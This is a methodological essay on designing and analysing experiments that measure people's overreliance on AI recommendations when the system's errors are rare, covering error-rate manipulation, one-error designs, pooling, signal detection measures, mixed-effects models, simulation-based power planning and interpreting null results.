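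That argument shows that the comparison is fair at the enriched error rate. To conclude that the difference would be equally large at the clinical rate, we also have to assume that the effect of the condition doesn't depend on vigilance. This is plausible when people have to examine every explanation, for example because their job requires them to record a reason for each decision.

It is much less plausible when reading the explanation is optional. Let *q* be the share of wrong recommendations that people check, and *d* the chance that they catch the error if they check. Assume that they accept everything they don't check. Then

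overreliance rate = 1 − *qd*.

Suppose an explanation raises people's chance of catching an error from 50% to 75% when they check a recommendation. With errors on 30% of trials, people might check 80% of recommendations, so the explanation would raise the share of errors they catch by 20 percentage points. With errors on 2% of trials, they might check 5% and stop reading the explanations on the rest, so the increase would be only 1.25 points.

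| Error rate | Share checked | Overreliance without explanation | Overreliance with explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 2% | 5% | 97.5% | 96.25% | 1.25 points |

The explanation is equally informative in both rows, but at a 2% error rate hardly anyone reads it. A different population might have 80% overreliance at 2% without the explanation and 60% with it. Their overreliance would be 20 points higher than at a 30% error rate, but the explanation would reduce it by the same amount. A study run only at 30% would find 60% and 40% for both populations and could not tell them apart. Testing the first population's 1.25-point benefit directly at 2%, with 50 trials and one error per person, would take about 3,000 people per group.

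Raising the error rate can also make an explanation look less useful than it is when errors are rare. Gegoff and colleagues explain that models of how people supervise machines assume people look at information when its expected value justifies the effort of getting it. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation costs a participant $1. Checking catches 50% of errors without an explanation and 75% with one, and the effort is worth 5 cents without it and 1 cent with it. At a 30% error rate, a check is worth 15 cents without the explanation (0.30 × 0.50 × $1) and 22.5 cents with it, so everyone checks, and the explanation lowers overreliance from 50% to 25%. At 2%, a check is worth 1 cent without the explanation and 1.5 cents with it, so only people with the explanation check. The explanation then lowers overreliance from 100% to 25%, three times the reduction at the 30% error rate.

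Real people don't do these calculations on every trial, but the example shows that the direction of the bias depends on the explanation. When errors are rare, a long explanation that improves a careful check may lose its value, while one that makes checking almost effortless, like the highlighted path in the maze, may gain value, provided people still glance at it.

Some evidence suggests that rarity can change the differences between conditions as well as overall performance. Kunar reports that when people searched for a letter T among Ls in experiments by Drew and colleagues, a wrong cue from the aid harmed performance more when targets were rare. However, this was a harm caused by an aid, and the experiments varied how rare the targets were rather than how rare the aid's errors were.

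In the vehicle task, participants took 14.3 seconds on average to make correct decisions with the 90% reliable program and 17.2 seconds with the 65% reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the fuller display rejected fewer of the more reliable program's errors because they scrutinised the display less, but had no eye-tracking data to confirm it. Participants had to state on every trial whether the program's information was accurate, which probably made them read the display more than an ordinary user would.

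Gegoff and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had varied both transparency and reliability. In one, people supervised a swarm of vehicles using advice that was 70% or 90% reliable. Transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, and its effect did not differ detectably between the two reliability levels. The other experiment compared 67% with 100% reliability, so it could not compare overreliance between the two levels, because overreliance can only occur when the advice is wrong.

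Ford and colleagues covered the widest range of error rates. Their explanations showed three training images that had led the network to its answer. In one experiment, 165 people saw error rates of 3%, 30% or 60%, and in another, 184 people saw 4%, 12%, 20% or 28%. Participants given explanations rated wrong classifications as slightly more correct, by 0.20 and 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and this effect did not vary significantly with the error rate. The experiments could easily have missed such variation, because each combination of error rate and explanation condition had only 23 to 28 people, and each person saw a single wrong item at the lowest rates. The outcome was also a rating, and participants, who could read the digits themselves, never had to decide whether to rely on the network.

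No published experiment appears to have compared people with and without explanations at several error rates typical of a highly reliable system, and measured whether they accepted the wrong recommendations. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, but without explanations. Studies that find a benefit from explanations tend to use planted errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues manipulated some of an AI's recommendations and measured automation bias, the tendency to go along with a wrong suggestion. The rate ranged from 30% among the most experienced radiologists to 41.7% among the least experienced. When the AI also showed heatmaps of the areas behind its recommendation, the overall rate was 17.8%. This is good evidence that radiologists can use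 heatmaps to catch errors, but it is an open question whether they would still look at them after hundreds of correct recommendations.

### Telling participants how reliable the system is

A researcher might hope to keep frequent errors from causing distrust by telling participants that the system is highly reliable, since what people hear about a system affects how they use it. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which describing a detection aid as more fallible reduced over-reliance on it. Truthfully announcing a raised error rate will therefore probably reduce the over-reliance that the researcher is trying to measure.

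People's own experience with automation soon starts to counteract a false description of its reliability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe a simulated warehouse task by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which the automation was always 75% reliable, but different groups were told that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. The groups told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability. The group told 90% gave more accurate estimates instead of accepting the 90% figure, so the exaggeration seems to have offset people's tendency to judge imperfect automation too harshly.

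A more extreme claim would be harder to sustain. With errors on 30% of trials, the first 20 trials contain six errors on average. A system that really was 98% reliable would make six or more errors in about two of every million sets of 20 trials. Participants who receive feedback, or who notice the errors themselves, have good reason to stop believing the researcher. Withholding feedback would keep the claim believable for longer, but it would also stop people learning from errors as they might in real use. The claim is also a deception, which the researcher has to justify to an ethics committee and explain to participants afterwards.

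People seem to need some consistency before they adjust to a system's reliability. In a simple shape-sorting task, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that reliability had less influence when aids of different reliability appeared in random order than when each had its own block. With random order, it mattered more whether the current suggestion was right. Mixing the aids may therefore weaken the effect of a high error rate, and it also makes the task less like working with one familiar system.

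Many researchers describe the error rate to participants only in words. Gegoff and colleagues told one group that mistakes might be "relatively common" and the other that the program was highly reliable but might occasionally be wrong. Each description matched what the group then saw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the errors. Knowing the true rate doesn't prevent the low-prevalence effect. The students who missed 51% of the rare blasts had practised with feedback, and the researchers told them the proportion of blasts before every block.

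A researcher can also tell participants how reliable the system normally is and that the session contains extra errors. This avoids deception, but it reveals that the study is about catching mistakes, so participants may look for them harder than they would at work.

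## Designs and measures that get more from each error

A researcher can also keep errors rare and try to learn more from each one.

### One critical error per person

In the running example, a study needs 167 responses to wrong recommendations per group if each participant sees one error, but 312 if each sees six. An error therefore provides the most information when researchers show it to a new participant. Participants who have not yet seen the system fail are also more like the users of a highly reliable system.

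Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used this design with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved an 8 in one version, making the suggestion too harsh, and a 2 in the other, making it too lenient. A label attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI system. Teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far each was from the grade the work deserved.

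With the harsh suggestion, teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label. A regression put the difference at 0.30 points, compared with 0.20 in the raw averages. With the lenient suggestion, the label made no significant difference. Each of the four versions had about 335 teachers. If the researchers had recorded only whether teachers kept the suggested grade, they would have had 80% power to detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between two versions.

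The experiment varied the label and the direction of the error, so it doesn't test an explanation. The same researchers have since registered a study that does, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025). Teachers in that study see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with brief context and a one-sentence rationale. If some of the AI grades are wrong, the study can measure how the added information affects overreliance.

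A study in which every suggestion is wrong has no wrongful rejection rate, so it can't distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. A single trial also gives people no experience of the system. The third experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provided that experience by putting the critical error at the end of a short series. An AI assistant advised 420 students on five questions each, and was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

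Half of the conditions gave feedback after each question. Half let students discuss the question with the assistant, and the others showed only a one-line hint stating its answer. On the final question, 42% of students accepted the assistant's wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after the one-line hint. This is close to a test of explanations because a conversation includes reasons. Here the reasons increased overreliance, but the researchers had instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, which designers of explanations usually don't do.

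The comparison between conversations and hints used all 420 students, but crossing the three factors split them into eight groups of 39 to 61. With one response per student, a comparison of two such groups has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 27 percentage points. Among students who had conversations without feedback, 48% accepted the final answer from an assistant that had always been wrong, and 38% accepted it from one that had always been right. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

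A one-error study also depends heavily on which error the researcher picks. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the student had felt unsure about. Without feedback, about nine in ten students accepted the assistant's answer, which left little room for acceptance to rise. If everyone sees the same error, the item ceiling described earlier applies in full, so each person's error should come from a large pool. The final-trial experiment partly did this by choosing each student's question from a set of 30.

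### Assigning people to right or wrong advice

Another design gives some people advice with errors and others advice without any. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned such a trial in *Trust or Verify?* to measure how far physicians over-rely on ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to error-free suggestions or to ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

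The comparison estimates how much worse physicians do when the advice contains errors. If correct advice raises a physician's score by *G* points compared with working alone and flawed advice lowers it by *H*, the difference between the groups is *G* + *H*. A 15-point difference could mean that flawed advice lowered scores by 15 points and correct advice had no effect, or that flawed advice lowered them by five and correct advice raised them by ten. Researchers would need a third group, working without advice, to separate the two effects.

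This design doesn't test an explanation either, because the groups differ only in whether the advice is right. The researcher would also have to randomise the explanation, which would split 44 physicians into four groups of 11. Only the 22 who received flawed advice would show whether the explanation reduced the harm. Testing whether the explanation helped more with flawed advice than with correct advice would require a much larger sample, because that is a test of an interaction.

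Optional advice makes differences even harder to detect. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If advice affects only those who read it, a 10-point effect among readers appears as a 7-point difference between the groups, and detecting it takes about twice as many participants as it would if everyone read the advice. Comparing only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT could bias the result, because people who choose to ask for help may differ from those who don't.

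A researcher who can recruit only a few specialists can give each of them both correct and wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Drops this large can be detected with 27 people, but a study of explanations would have to detect whether an explanation makes the drop smaller, which is harder.

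### Pooling errors from many studies

Aviation researchers have the same shortage of data, because they can truly surprise each pilot only once in a flight simulator. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues note in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that eight to ten pilots are often enough to evaluate routine flying but too few to study reactions to rare events. If four of eight pilots miss an event, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 16% to 84%.

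In *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) combined data from 35 flight-simulation studies of unexpected events, such as engine failures or another aircraft on the runway. They divided the total number of missed events across studies by the total number of events. If pilots missed 1 of 5 events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the pooled miss rate is 31/55, or 56%. Averaging the two studies' rates would give 40%, because the five observations would count as much as the fifty. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) contains the group's fullest description of the method.

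Overall, pilots missed 32% of the events, although every event was clearly visible. The journal version, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (2009), breaks this rate down by where the event appeared and whether it was the pilot's first.

| Location of event | First unexpected event | Later unexpected events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

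The difference between first and later events outside the window was highly significant, though few of the original studies could have established it alone. Two of the papers give miss rates of 29% for events outside and 39% for those inside, but *Predicting Pilot Performance* gives 55% outside and 19% inside. It still concludes that pilots notice rare events better in the forward view, which fits the other papers' figures rather than its own.

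One pooled comparison, from four of the studies, resembles a study of explanations. Pilots had to notice wrong instructions from air traffic control, sometimes with a display that drew the instructed route. They missed 64% of the errors with the drawing and 65% without it. For subtle errors, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway, they missed 75% with it and 86% without (*p* = 0.057).

Pooling counts in this way can also create effects that appear in none of the studies. For example, the pooled counts could show an effect even if one study used obvious errors, another used convincing ones, and the explanation made no difference in either.

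| | Accepted with explanation | Accepted without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Convincing errors | 6 of 10 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Pooled | 14 of 50 (28%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

The pooled difference of 24 points is statistically significant, but it arises only because more of the people with explanations saw obvious errors. Something similar may have happened in the aviation data. Pilots with head-up displays, which project flight information onto their forward view, missed more events overall but fewer first events (37% against 48%). *Identifying Black Swans* suggests that the reversal arose because several studies without a head-up display used another display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

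Researchers can pool studies by calculating the explanation's effect within each study and averaging those effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This preserves the comparison between randomly assigned groups within each study. The studies have to report how many wrong recommendations people accepted in each condition, and they have to be similar enough for the average to be meaningful. Pooling can't remove a bias that all the studies share, such as an unrealistically high error rate.

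### Short bursts of frequent errors

A researcher can concentrate errors in one part of a session instead of spreading them evenly. In a 200-trial session at 95% reliability, two of the ten errors could fall in 160 ordinary trials and the other eight in a burst of 40 trials. The system is then wrong on about 1% of the ordinary trials and 20% of the burst trials, while its overall reliability stays at 95%.

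Visual-search research suggests that people behave differently around a burst. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. The only method that raised detection was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among trials with rare targets and no feedback. It also raised false alarms. People seem to have become more willing to report a target without getting better at telling whether one was there.

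In a study of recommendations, the equivalent would be people rejecting more of both the wrong and the correct recommendations. A researcher should therefore report the burst separately from the ordinary trials and measure wrongful rejections in both. The burst shows how people respond once failures become common, which matters if the real system's failures come in clusters. The ordinary trials still contain only two errors, and people may be more suspicious during those trials if they come after the burst.

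Frequent errors may be more useful for measuring how people differ. Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with targets on half the trials in one block and a tenth in another. Scores in the two blocks correlated at 0.67. If performance with frequent errors predicted overreliance on rare ones equally well, adjusting for it would remove 0.67², or 45%, of the variance in people's scores, and the study would need 45% fewer participants. But each of their blocks contained 27 targets, and with two rare errors per person, chance would make the correlation much weaker. The extra block also takes time and shows participants that the system can fail.

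### Recording more than acceptance

Recording only whether people accept or reject a suggestion loses information. If their judgements follow a normal curve and the researcher records only which side of the middle each one falls on, detecting a small shift takes about 57% more people (a factor of π/2) than recording the judgements themselves. The grading experiment avoided this loss. A teacher who raised the harsh grade from 5 to 6 and another who raised it to 8 had both rejected the suggestion, but only the second had fully corrected it. When the right answer is known, distance from it measures performance directly.

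A shift towards the recommendation is not, by itself. Researchers who collect an estimate before and after the advice often calculate

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate).

Someone who moves from an estimate of 40 to 55 after seeing a recommendation of 60 has given the recommendation a weight of 0.75, because they moved 15 of the 20 points toward it. This shift increases their error from 2 to 13 if the right answer is 42, but reduces it from 18 to 3 if the right answer is 58. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so a larger shift can also be the better response. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the recommendation, and unstable when the two are close.

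A similar before-and-after design works for decisions that are not numerical. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish physicians made decisions about possible urinary infections before and after seeing a test result or an AI prediction of equal accuracy. The first decision shows what each physician would have done without the signal. However, asking for it takes time, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given.

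Measuring changes in confidence can reveal influence too weak to change someone's answer. In the first of the experiments with the AI assistant, students' confidence moved significantly further towards the assistant's answer when it had always been right than when it had been right half the time (*p* = 0.026), but the difference in how many accepted its answer was not significant (*p* = 0.086). A change in confidence doesn't measure the quality of decisions, though, because a person whose confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 60% still gives the right answer.

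Ratings of the system are a poorer measure. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students noticed to some extent that the unhelpful assistant was wrong more often, but they relied on it as much as on the helpful one.

Researchers can measure checking on every trial, including those where the system is right. In a 120-trial session with six errors, that gives 120 observations per person instead of six. In the earlier model, overreliance is 1 − *qd*, where *q* is the share of wrong recommendations that people check and *d* is their chance of catching an error when they check. Researchers could estimate *q* in a realistic session from how often people open the explanation or the source documents, and *d* in a separate test with many errors where everyone has to check. If people check 30% of recommendations and catch 75% of the errors they check, the predicted overreliance rate is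 1 − 0.30 × 0.75, or 77.5%. The prediction fails if people check less carefully when errors are rare, or if something about the wrong recommendations prompts them to check.

Response time and gaze are also available on every trial, but they are harder to interpret. A quick decision may mean that someone skipped the explanation or that the explanation made the answer obvious, and people can look at a clue without understanding it. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied drivers who had to take over when automated steering failed without warning. Their reaction times were similarly hard to interpret. A two-second reaction is safe if the car would take five seconds to leave its lane, but leaves only half a second to spare if it would take 2.5. The researchers therefore measured how much time remained when the driver took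 over, which reflects safety more directly than reaction time does.

### Separating judgement from suspicion

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether an explanation improves judgement or only makes people warier. It assumes that each recommendation gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the person accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Write *z*(*x*) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. With *w* for the wrongful rejection rate and *o* for the overreliance rate,

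sensitivity *d′* = *z*(1 − *w*) − *z*(*o*)

criterion *c* = −½[*z*(1 − *w*) + *z*(*o*)].

Sensitivity measures how well people judge the automation's output, as in the vehicle experiment, while a higher criterion means that they need more convincing before they accept it. Two explanations can both halve overreliance but have very different effects on these measures.

| | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | *d′* | *c* |
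|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Explanation that improves judgement | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Explanation that only adds suspicion | 81% | 30% | 1.39 | −0.17 |

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used measures of this kind to find a change that accuracy did not show. Seventy people looked for mines in sonar images with an automated aid that was 83% reliable in both of its settings but raised false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the images without mines. Participants' accuracy was almost the same in both, at 81% and 82%. But participants who had not been told about the setting became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, while those who had been told did not change significantly. The signal in that study was the mine, but a study of overreliance has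 to define the signal as a correct recommendation, as in the formulas above.

Signal detection measures don't make up for having few errors. With six error trials and 114 correct ones, the six errors contribute almost 90% of the chance variation in a person's *d′*. Someone who accepts all or none of the wrong recommendations has an infinite score, which researchers usually avoid by adding half a response to each count. With two errors and a true overreliance rate of 50%, half the participants would need that correction, and it would largely determine their scores. Estimating sensitivity for the whole group in one model is better.

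### Models that use every response

A mixed-effects logistic model analyses individual responses instead of each person's average. For wrong recommendations, it might be

log-odds of acceptance = *b*₀ + *b*₁*E* + *u* + *v* + *Eg*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *E* is 1 with the explanation and 0 without it. The term *u* is a person's general tendency to accept, *v* is how convincing an error is, and *g* is how much the explanation's effect on that error differs from its average effect, *b*₁. The model also handles people with different numbers of errors.

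Bayesian hierarchical models have the same structure but also combine the data with prior assumptions, and they express their conclusions as probabilities. Both kinds of model pull extreme individual scores towards the average. In the running example, the best estimate of a person's overreliance rate gives their own score a weight of

*t* / [*t* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − *t*)/*k*],

where *t* is the variance between people's true rates, *p* the group average and *k* the number of errors. With *t* = 0.04 and *p* = 50%, the weight is 0.28 for two errors and 0.53 for six. Someone who accepts neither of two wrong recommendations therefore has an estimated rate of 36%, and someone who accepts none of six has an estimated rate of 23%.

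Mole and colleagues used a Bayesian hierarchical model to separate variation between drivers from variation within each driver's responses. They could then predict how often new drivers would respond too late, which an average can't show. They had plenty of data because every 15-second trial contained a steering fault, although some faults were negligible. Such a model improves estimates for individuals, but with only two errors per person, its conclusions would depend much more on the prior assumptions.

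Whether an interaction is significant can also depend on the scale used to test it. In the final-trial experiment, the researchers tested whether feedback strengthened the effect of the assistant's record more for conversations than for hints. Feedback strengthened it by 56 percentage points for conversations and 16 for hints. If the eight groups were equal in size, this 40-point difference would have a standard error of about 16 points and would be significant. It was not significant on the log-odds scale that the researchers had chosen in advance (*p* = 0.31), because a fall from 25% to 6% counts for much more on that scale than in percentage points. Researchers should decide beforehand which scale answers their question.

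### Planning a study by simulation

Programs such as G*Power don't cover mixed-effects logistic models. In *A Tutorial on Tailored Simulation-Based Sample-Size Planning for Experimental Designs*, Pargent, Koch and colleagues (2024) recommend simulating data like those the study will collect, analysing them as planned, and counting how often the analysis detects the effect.

Suppose a researcher simulates a planned study with 60 people per group, 120 trials per person and a system that is 95% reliable. Each person sees six errors, drawn at random from a pool of 40 shared by both groups.

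1. Define the quantity of interest, here the difference in overreliance between the groups, averaged over people and errors.
2. Choose the assumed rates. Overreliance is 50% without the explanation and 35% with it, so set *b*₀ to 0 and *b*₁ to −0.75.
3. Choose the variances. Give *u* a standard deviation of 0.95, which spreads people's true rates by about 20 points, and give *v* and *g* standard deviations of 0.5.
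4. Draw a value of *u* for each person and values of *v* and *g* for each error item.
5. Assign six items to each person, calculate the probability of acceptance for each response, and draw "accept" or "reject" with that probability.
6. Fit the planned model to the invented data and record whether the explanation's effect is significant at the 0.05 threshold.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.
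8. Repeat everything with *b*₁ set to 0. About 5% of the results should be significant. A much higher share means that the analysis produces too many false positives.
9. Change the number of people, errors or items until the power is high enough.

With a *b*₁ of −0.75, a typical person has a 32% chance of accepting a typical error, but the average over everyone is about 35%. The two rates differ because the model is logistic, and the gap grows as people and items vary more. Pargent and colleagues advise simulating a large data set and checking that its rates look plausible to someone who knows the field.

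The approximate formulas used earlier put the power of this example at just over 80%, so a very different answer from the simulation would suggest a mistake in the code. With 1,000 repetitions, a simulated estimate near 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 points. If everyone saw the same six errors, power would fall to about two thirds. Exclusions also increase the number of people a study needs to recruit. The final-trial experiment used a simulation based on pilot data to set its target of 400 students, and it lost 13% of the 486 who completed it. At that rate, a study would need to recruit about 70 people per group to have 60 usable ones.

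In the tutorial's worked example, each participant sees only about seven wrong AI recommendations. The hypothetical study has 100 participants, about a quarter of them radiologists and the rest medical students, who each judge 50 brain scans. Two thirds of the scans come with AI advice, which is right 80% of the time. Pargent and colleagues assume that wrong advice lowers students' accuracy from 70% to 40%, but radiologists' only from 90% to 85%. With 25 radiologists, the power to detect that five-point drop is only about one in three. The study's hypothesis requires all four comparisons between advice and no advice to be significant, so the chance of confirming it can be no higher than that.

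A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Pargent and colleagues warn against taking the effect size from a small pilot, because that estimate can be badly biased. It is safer to choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice and to try several plausible values for each variance.

### Matching the remedy to the study

| Situation | Remedy | Main cost | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
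| People are easy to recruit and the first error matters most | One critical error per person, from a large pool | Many participants | Says little about later errors |
| The question is how much harm wrong advice does | Random assignment to advice with or without errors | Some participants see no errors | Tests an explanation only if it is randomised too |
| Several small studies have used similar tasks | Average the effects found within each study | Needs error counts for every condition | Biases that all the studies share |
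| Real failures come in clusters | Bursts of errors, analysed separately | People may reject more correct advice | Few errors in the ordinary trials |
| Specialists are scarce and the answer is a number | Distance from the right answer, with a first estimate | Extra time on each trial | Needs a known right answer |
| Errors are extremely rare and checking is visible | Record checking throughout and test error-catching separately | A second test | Assumes people check equally well in both |
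| The explanation may only make people suspicious | Sensitivity and criterion | Needs correct recommendations as well as errors | Few errors still make sensitivity imprecise |
| People and items both vary | Mixed-effects or Bayesian model, planned by simulation | Assumptions about rates and variances | Cannot replace missing error trials |

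## What a finding of no difference shows

Even a carefully designed study may find no significant difference in overreliance between people with and without explanations. This could mean that the explanations don't work, or that the study measured their effect too imprecisely to detect it. A reader can't tell which from the finding alone.

### What the interval includes

In the running example, an explanation lowers overreliance from 50% to 35%. Suppose a study has 30 people per group and each person sees two wrong recommendations. The earlier formula gives a score variance of 0.145 without the explanation and 0.134 with it, so the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(0.279/30), or 9.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points, on either side of the observed difference.

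If the researchers observe an 8-point fall in the overreliance rate, the confidence interval runs from an 11-point rise to a 27-point fall. It includes zero, so the result isn't significant. It also includes the true benefit of 15 points and much larger benefits. Even if the two groups had the same observed overreliance rate, the interval would include a 15-point benefit.

The true benefit is 1.56 standard errors from zero, so about 34% of such studies would detect it. The other 66% would find no significant difference, compared with 95% if the explanation had no effect. Someone who first thought a 15-point benefit and no benefit were equally likely should still give the benefit a 41% chance after a non-significant result. If the study had 80% power, that chance would fall to 17%.

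### Significant results exaggerate the benefit

Low power also distorts significant results. In this study, an observed difference must be at least 19 points to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction overstates the 15-point benefit by at least a quarter. The average significant estimate would be about 25 points.

If the true benefit of explanations were 15 points and 100 research groups ran the study, about 34 would report a benefit, averaging 25 points, and 66 would report no difference. A reviewer who counted results would wrongly conclude that explanations usually fail, while one who read only the successes would think they help much more than they do.

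Researchers who plan a follow-up around the 25-point estimate would recruit about 35 people per group, expecting 80% power. Their power to detect the actual 15-point benefit would be 39%, so the follow-up would probably fail to replicate a real effect.

The exaggeration is worse when the true effect is smaller. If the explanation lowered overreliance by 5 points, only about 8% of these studies would find a significant difference. Those that did would overstate the true effect almost fourfold or more, and about one in 12 would report that the explanation increased overreliance.

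### Testing whether a difference is too small to matter

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. They choose the smallest such difference, called the margin, before seeing the results. The usual method uses two tests at the 0.05 threshold, one to check whether the true difference is above the lower margin and the other to check whether it is below the upper margin. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins.

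The choice of margin depends on how much harm an accepted error does. With a 95% reliable system, a 15-point fall in overreliance prevents 7.5 accepted errors per 1,000 recommendations, and a 5-point fall prevents 2.5. In cancer screening, preventing 2.5 errors per 1,000 may be well worthwhile.

With 30 people per group and two errors each, the 90% interval extends about 16 points either way, so the study could not establish equivalence within 15 points even if the two groups had identical overreliance rates. The next table shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if overreliance was 50% in both groups.

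| Margin | People per group, two errors each | People per group, six errors each | People per group, 20 errors each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 111 | 58 | 39 |
| 10 points | 249 | 129 | 87 |
| 5 points | 994 | 514 | 346 |

Ruling out a small benefit takes more data than detecting a large one. A researcher who only needs to rule out a useful benefit, and not harm, can run just one of the two tests, which requires somewhat fewer participants.

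A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means that the data were three times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Many researchers treat 3 as the minimum for moderate evidence. To calculate the factor, the researcher has to specify how large an effect the alternative predicts.

Suppose the alternative says that the true difference follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation *τ*. For an observed difference *d* with standard error *e*, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is approximately

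√(1 + *τ*²/*e*²) × exp[−*d*²*τ*² / (2*e*²(*e*² + *τ*²))].

In the example, *d* is 8 points and *e* is 9.6. If *τ* is 15 points, the factor is about 1.4, so the data barely favour either hypothesis. If *τ* is 50 points, the same data give a factor of 3.8, because the alternative then predicts differences of more than 50 points about a third of the time, and almost any ordinary result counts against it. A Bayes factor is therefore informative only if the alternative predicts plausible effects. With *τ* at 15 points and two errors per person, a study would need about 100 people per group to reach a factor of 3, even if it observed no difference.

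### When errors are plentiful

Many studies may find no benefit because explanations often don't help. Experiments in which participants see many wrong recommendations test this best.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with a total of 731 people, using a system that was wrong on about a fifth of trials. In the first experiment, highlighting the system's path reduced overreliance on hard mazes, but there was no detectable reduction on easy or medium ones. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An easy maze takes little effort to solve, so an explanation saves hardly any work.

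Their other experiments fit this account. People overrelied more when the path was described in words than when it was highlighted, which is easier to follow. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. The 15 people who saw an explanation that turned the path blue after it crossed a wall accepted none of the wrong answers. Each person saw three errors, and zero acceptances in 45 responses is compatible with a true overreliance rate of up to about 8%, but an effect this large can be detected even with very few errors.

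For easy mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted equal overreliance with and without the explanation and listed the prediction as confirmed, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimated difference was 0.16, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −1.68 to 2.17. These figures appear to be in log-odds. If so, and if overreliance without the explanation were 20%, the interval would include both a fall to 3% and a rise to 57%. An interval that includes zero doesn't confirm equality, and a study with less data is more likely to produce such an interval.

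For medium mazes, the estimate was 0.92 in favour of explanations, with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08. For hard mazes, it was 1.74, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.76. These estimates differ by only about one standard error, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that explanations help more on hard mazes than on medium ones. The benefit on hard mazes is better supported because it appeared again in the bonus experiment, which had 114 new participants.

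Language models can write fluent explanations of their answers, and two large experiments suggest that these explanations can make people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some people also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person made 20 decisions with feedback, for a total of about 6,400 trials, and the model was wrong on roughly 30% of them.

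Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four explanation conditions (*p* = 0.44), but acceptance of the model's predictions did (*p* = 0.03). People accepted significantly more predictions with the neutral explanation than with no explanation. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose about as much as acceptance of correct ones, and sometimes more.

With about six errors per person and 80 people in each explanation condition, this study had far more error trials than most, but its accuracy comparison was still fairly insensitive. If people were right about 70% of the time, chance variation alone would prevent a comparison of two conditions from detecting a difference smaller than about 4.5 points with 80% power. An explanation that worked only by reducing overreliance would have to reduce it by 15 points to improve accuracy that much. The accuracy result therefore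 doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The apparent rise in acceptance of wrong predictions is stronger evidence against one.

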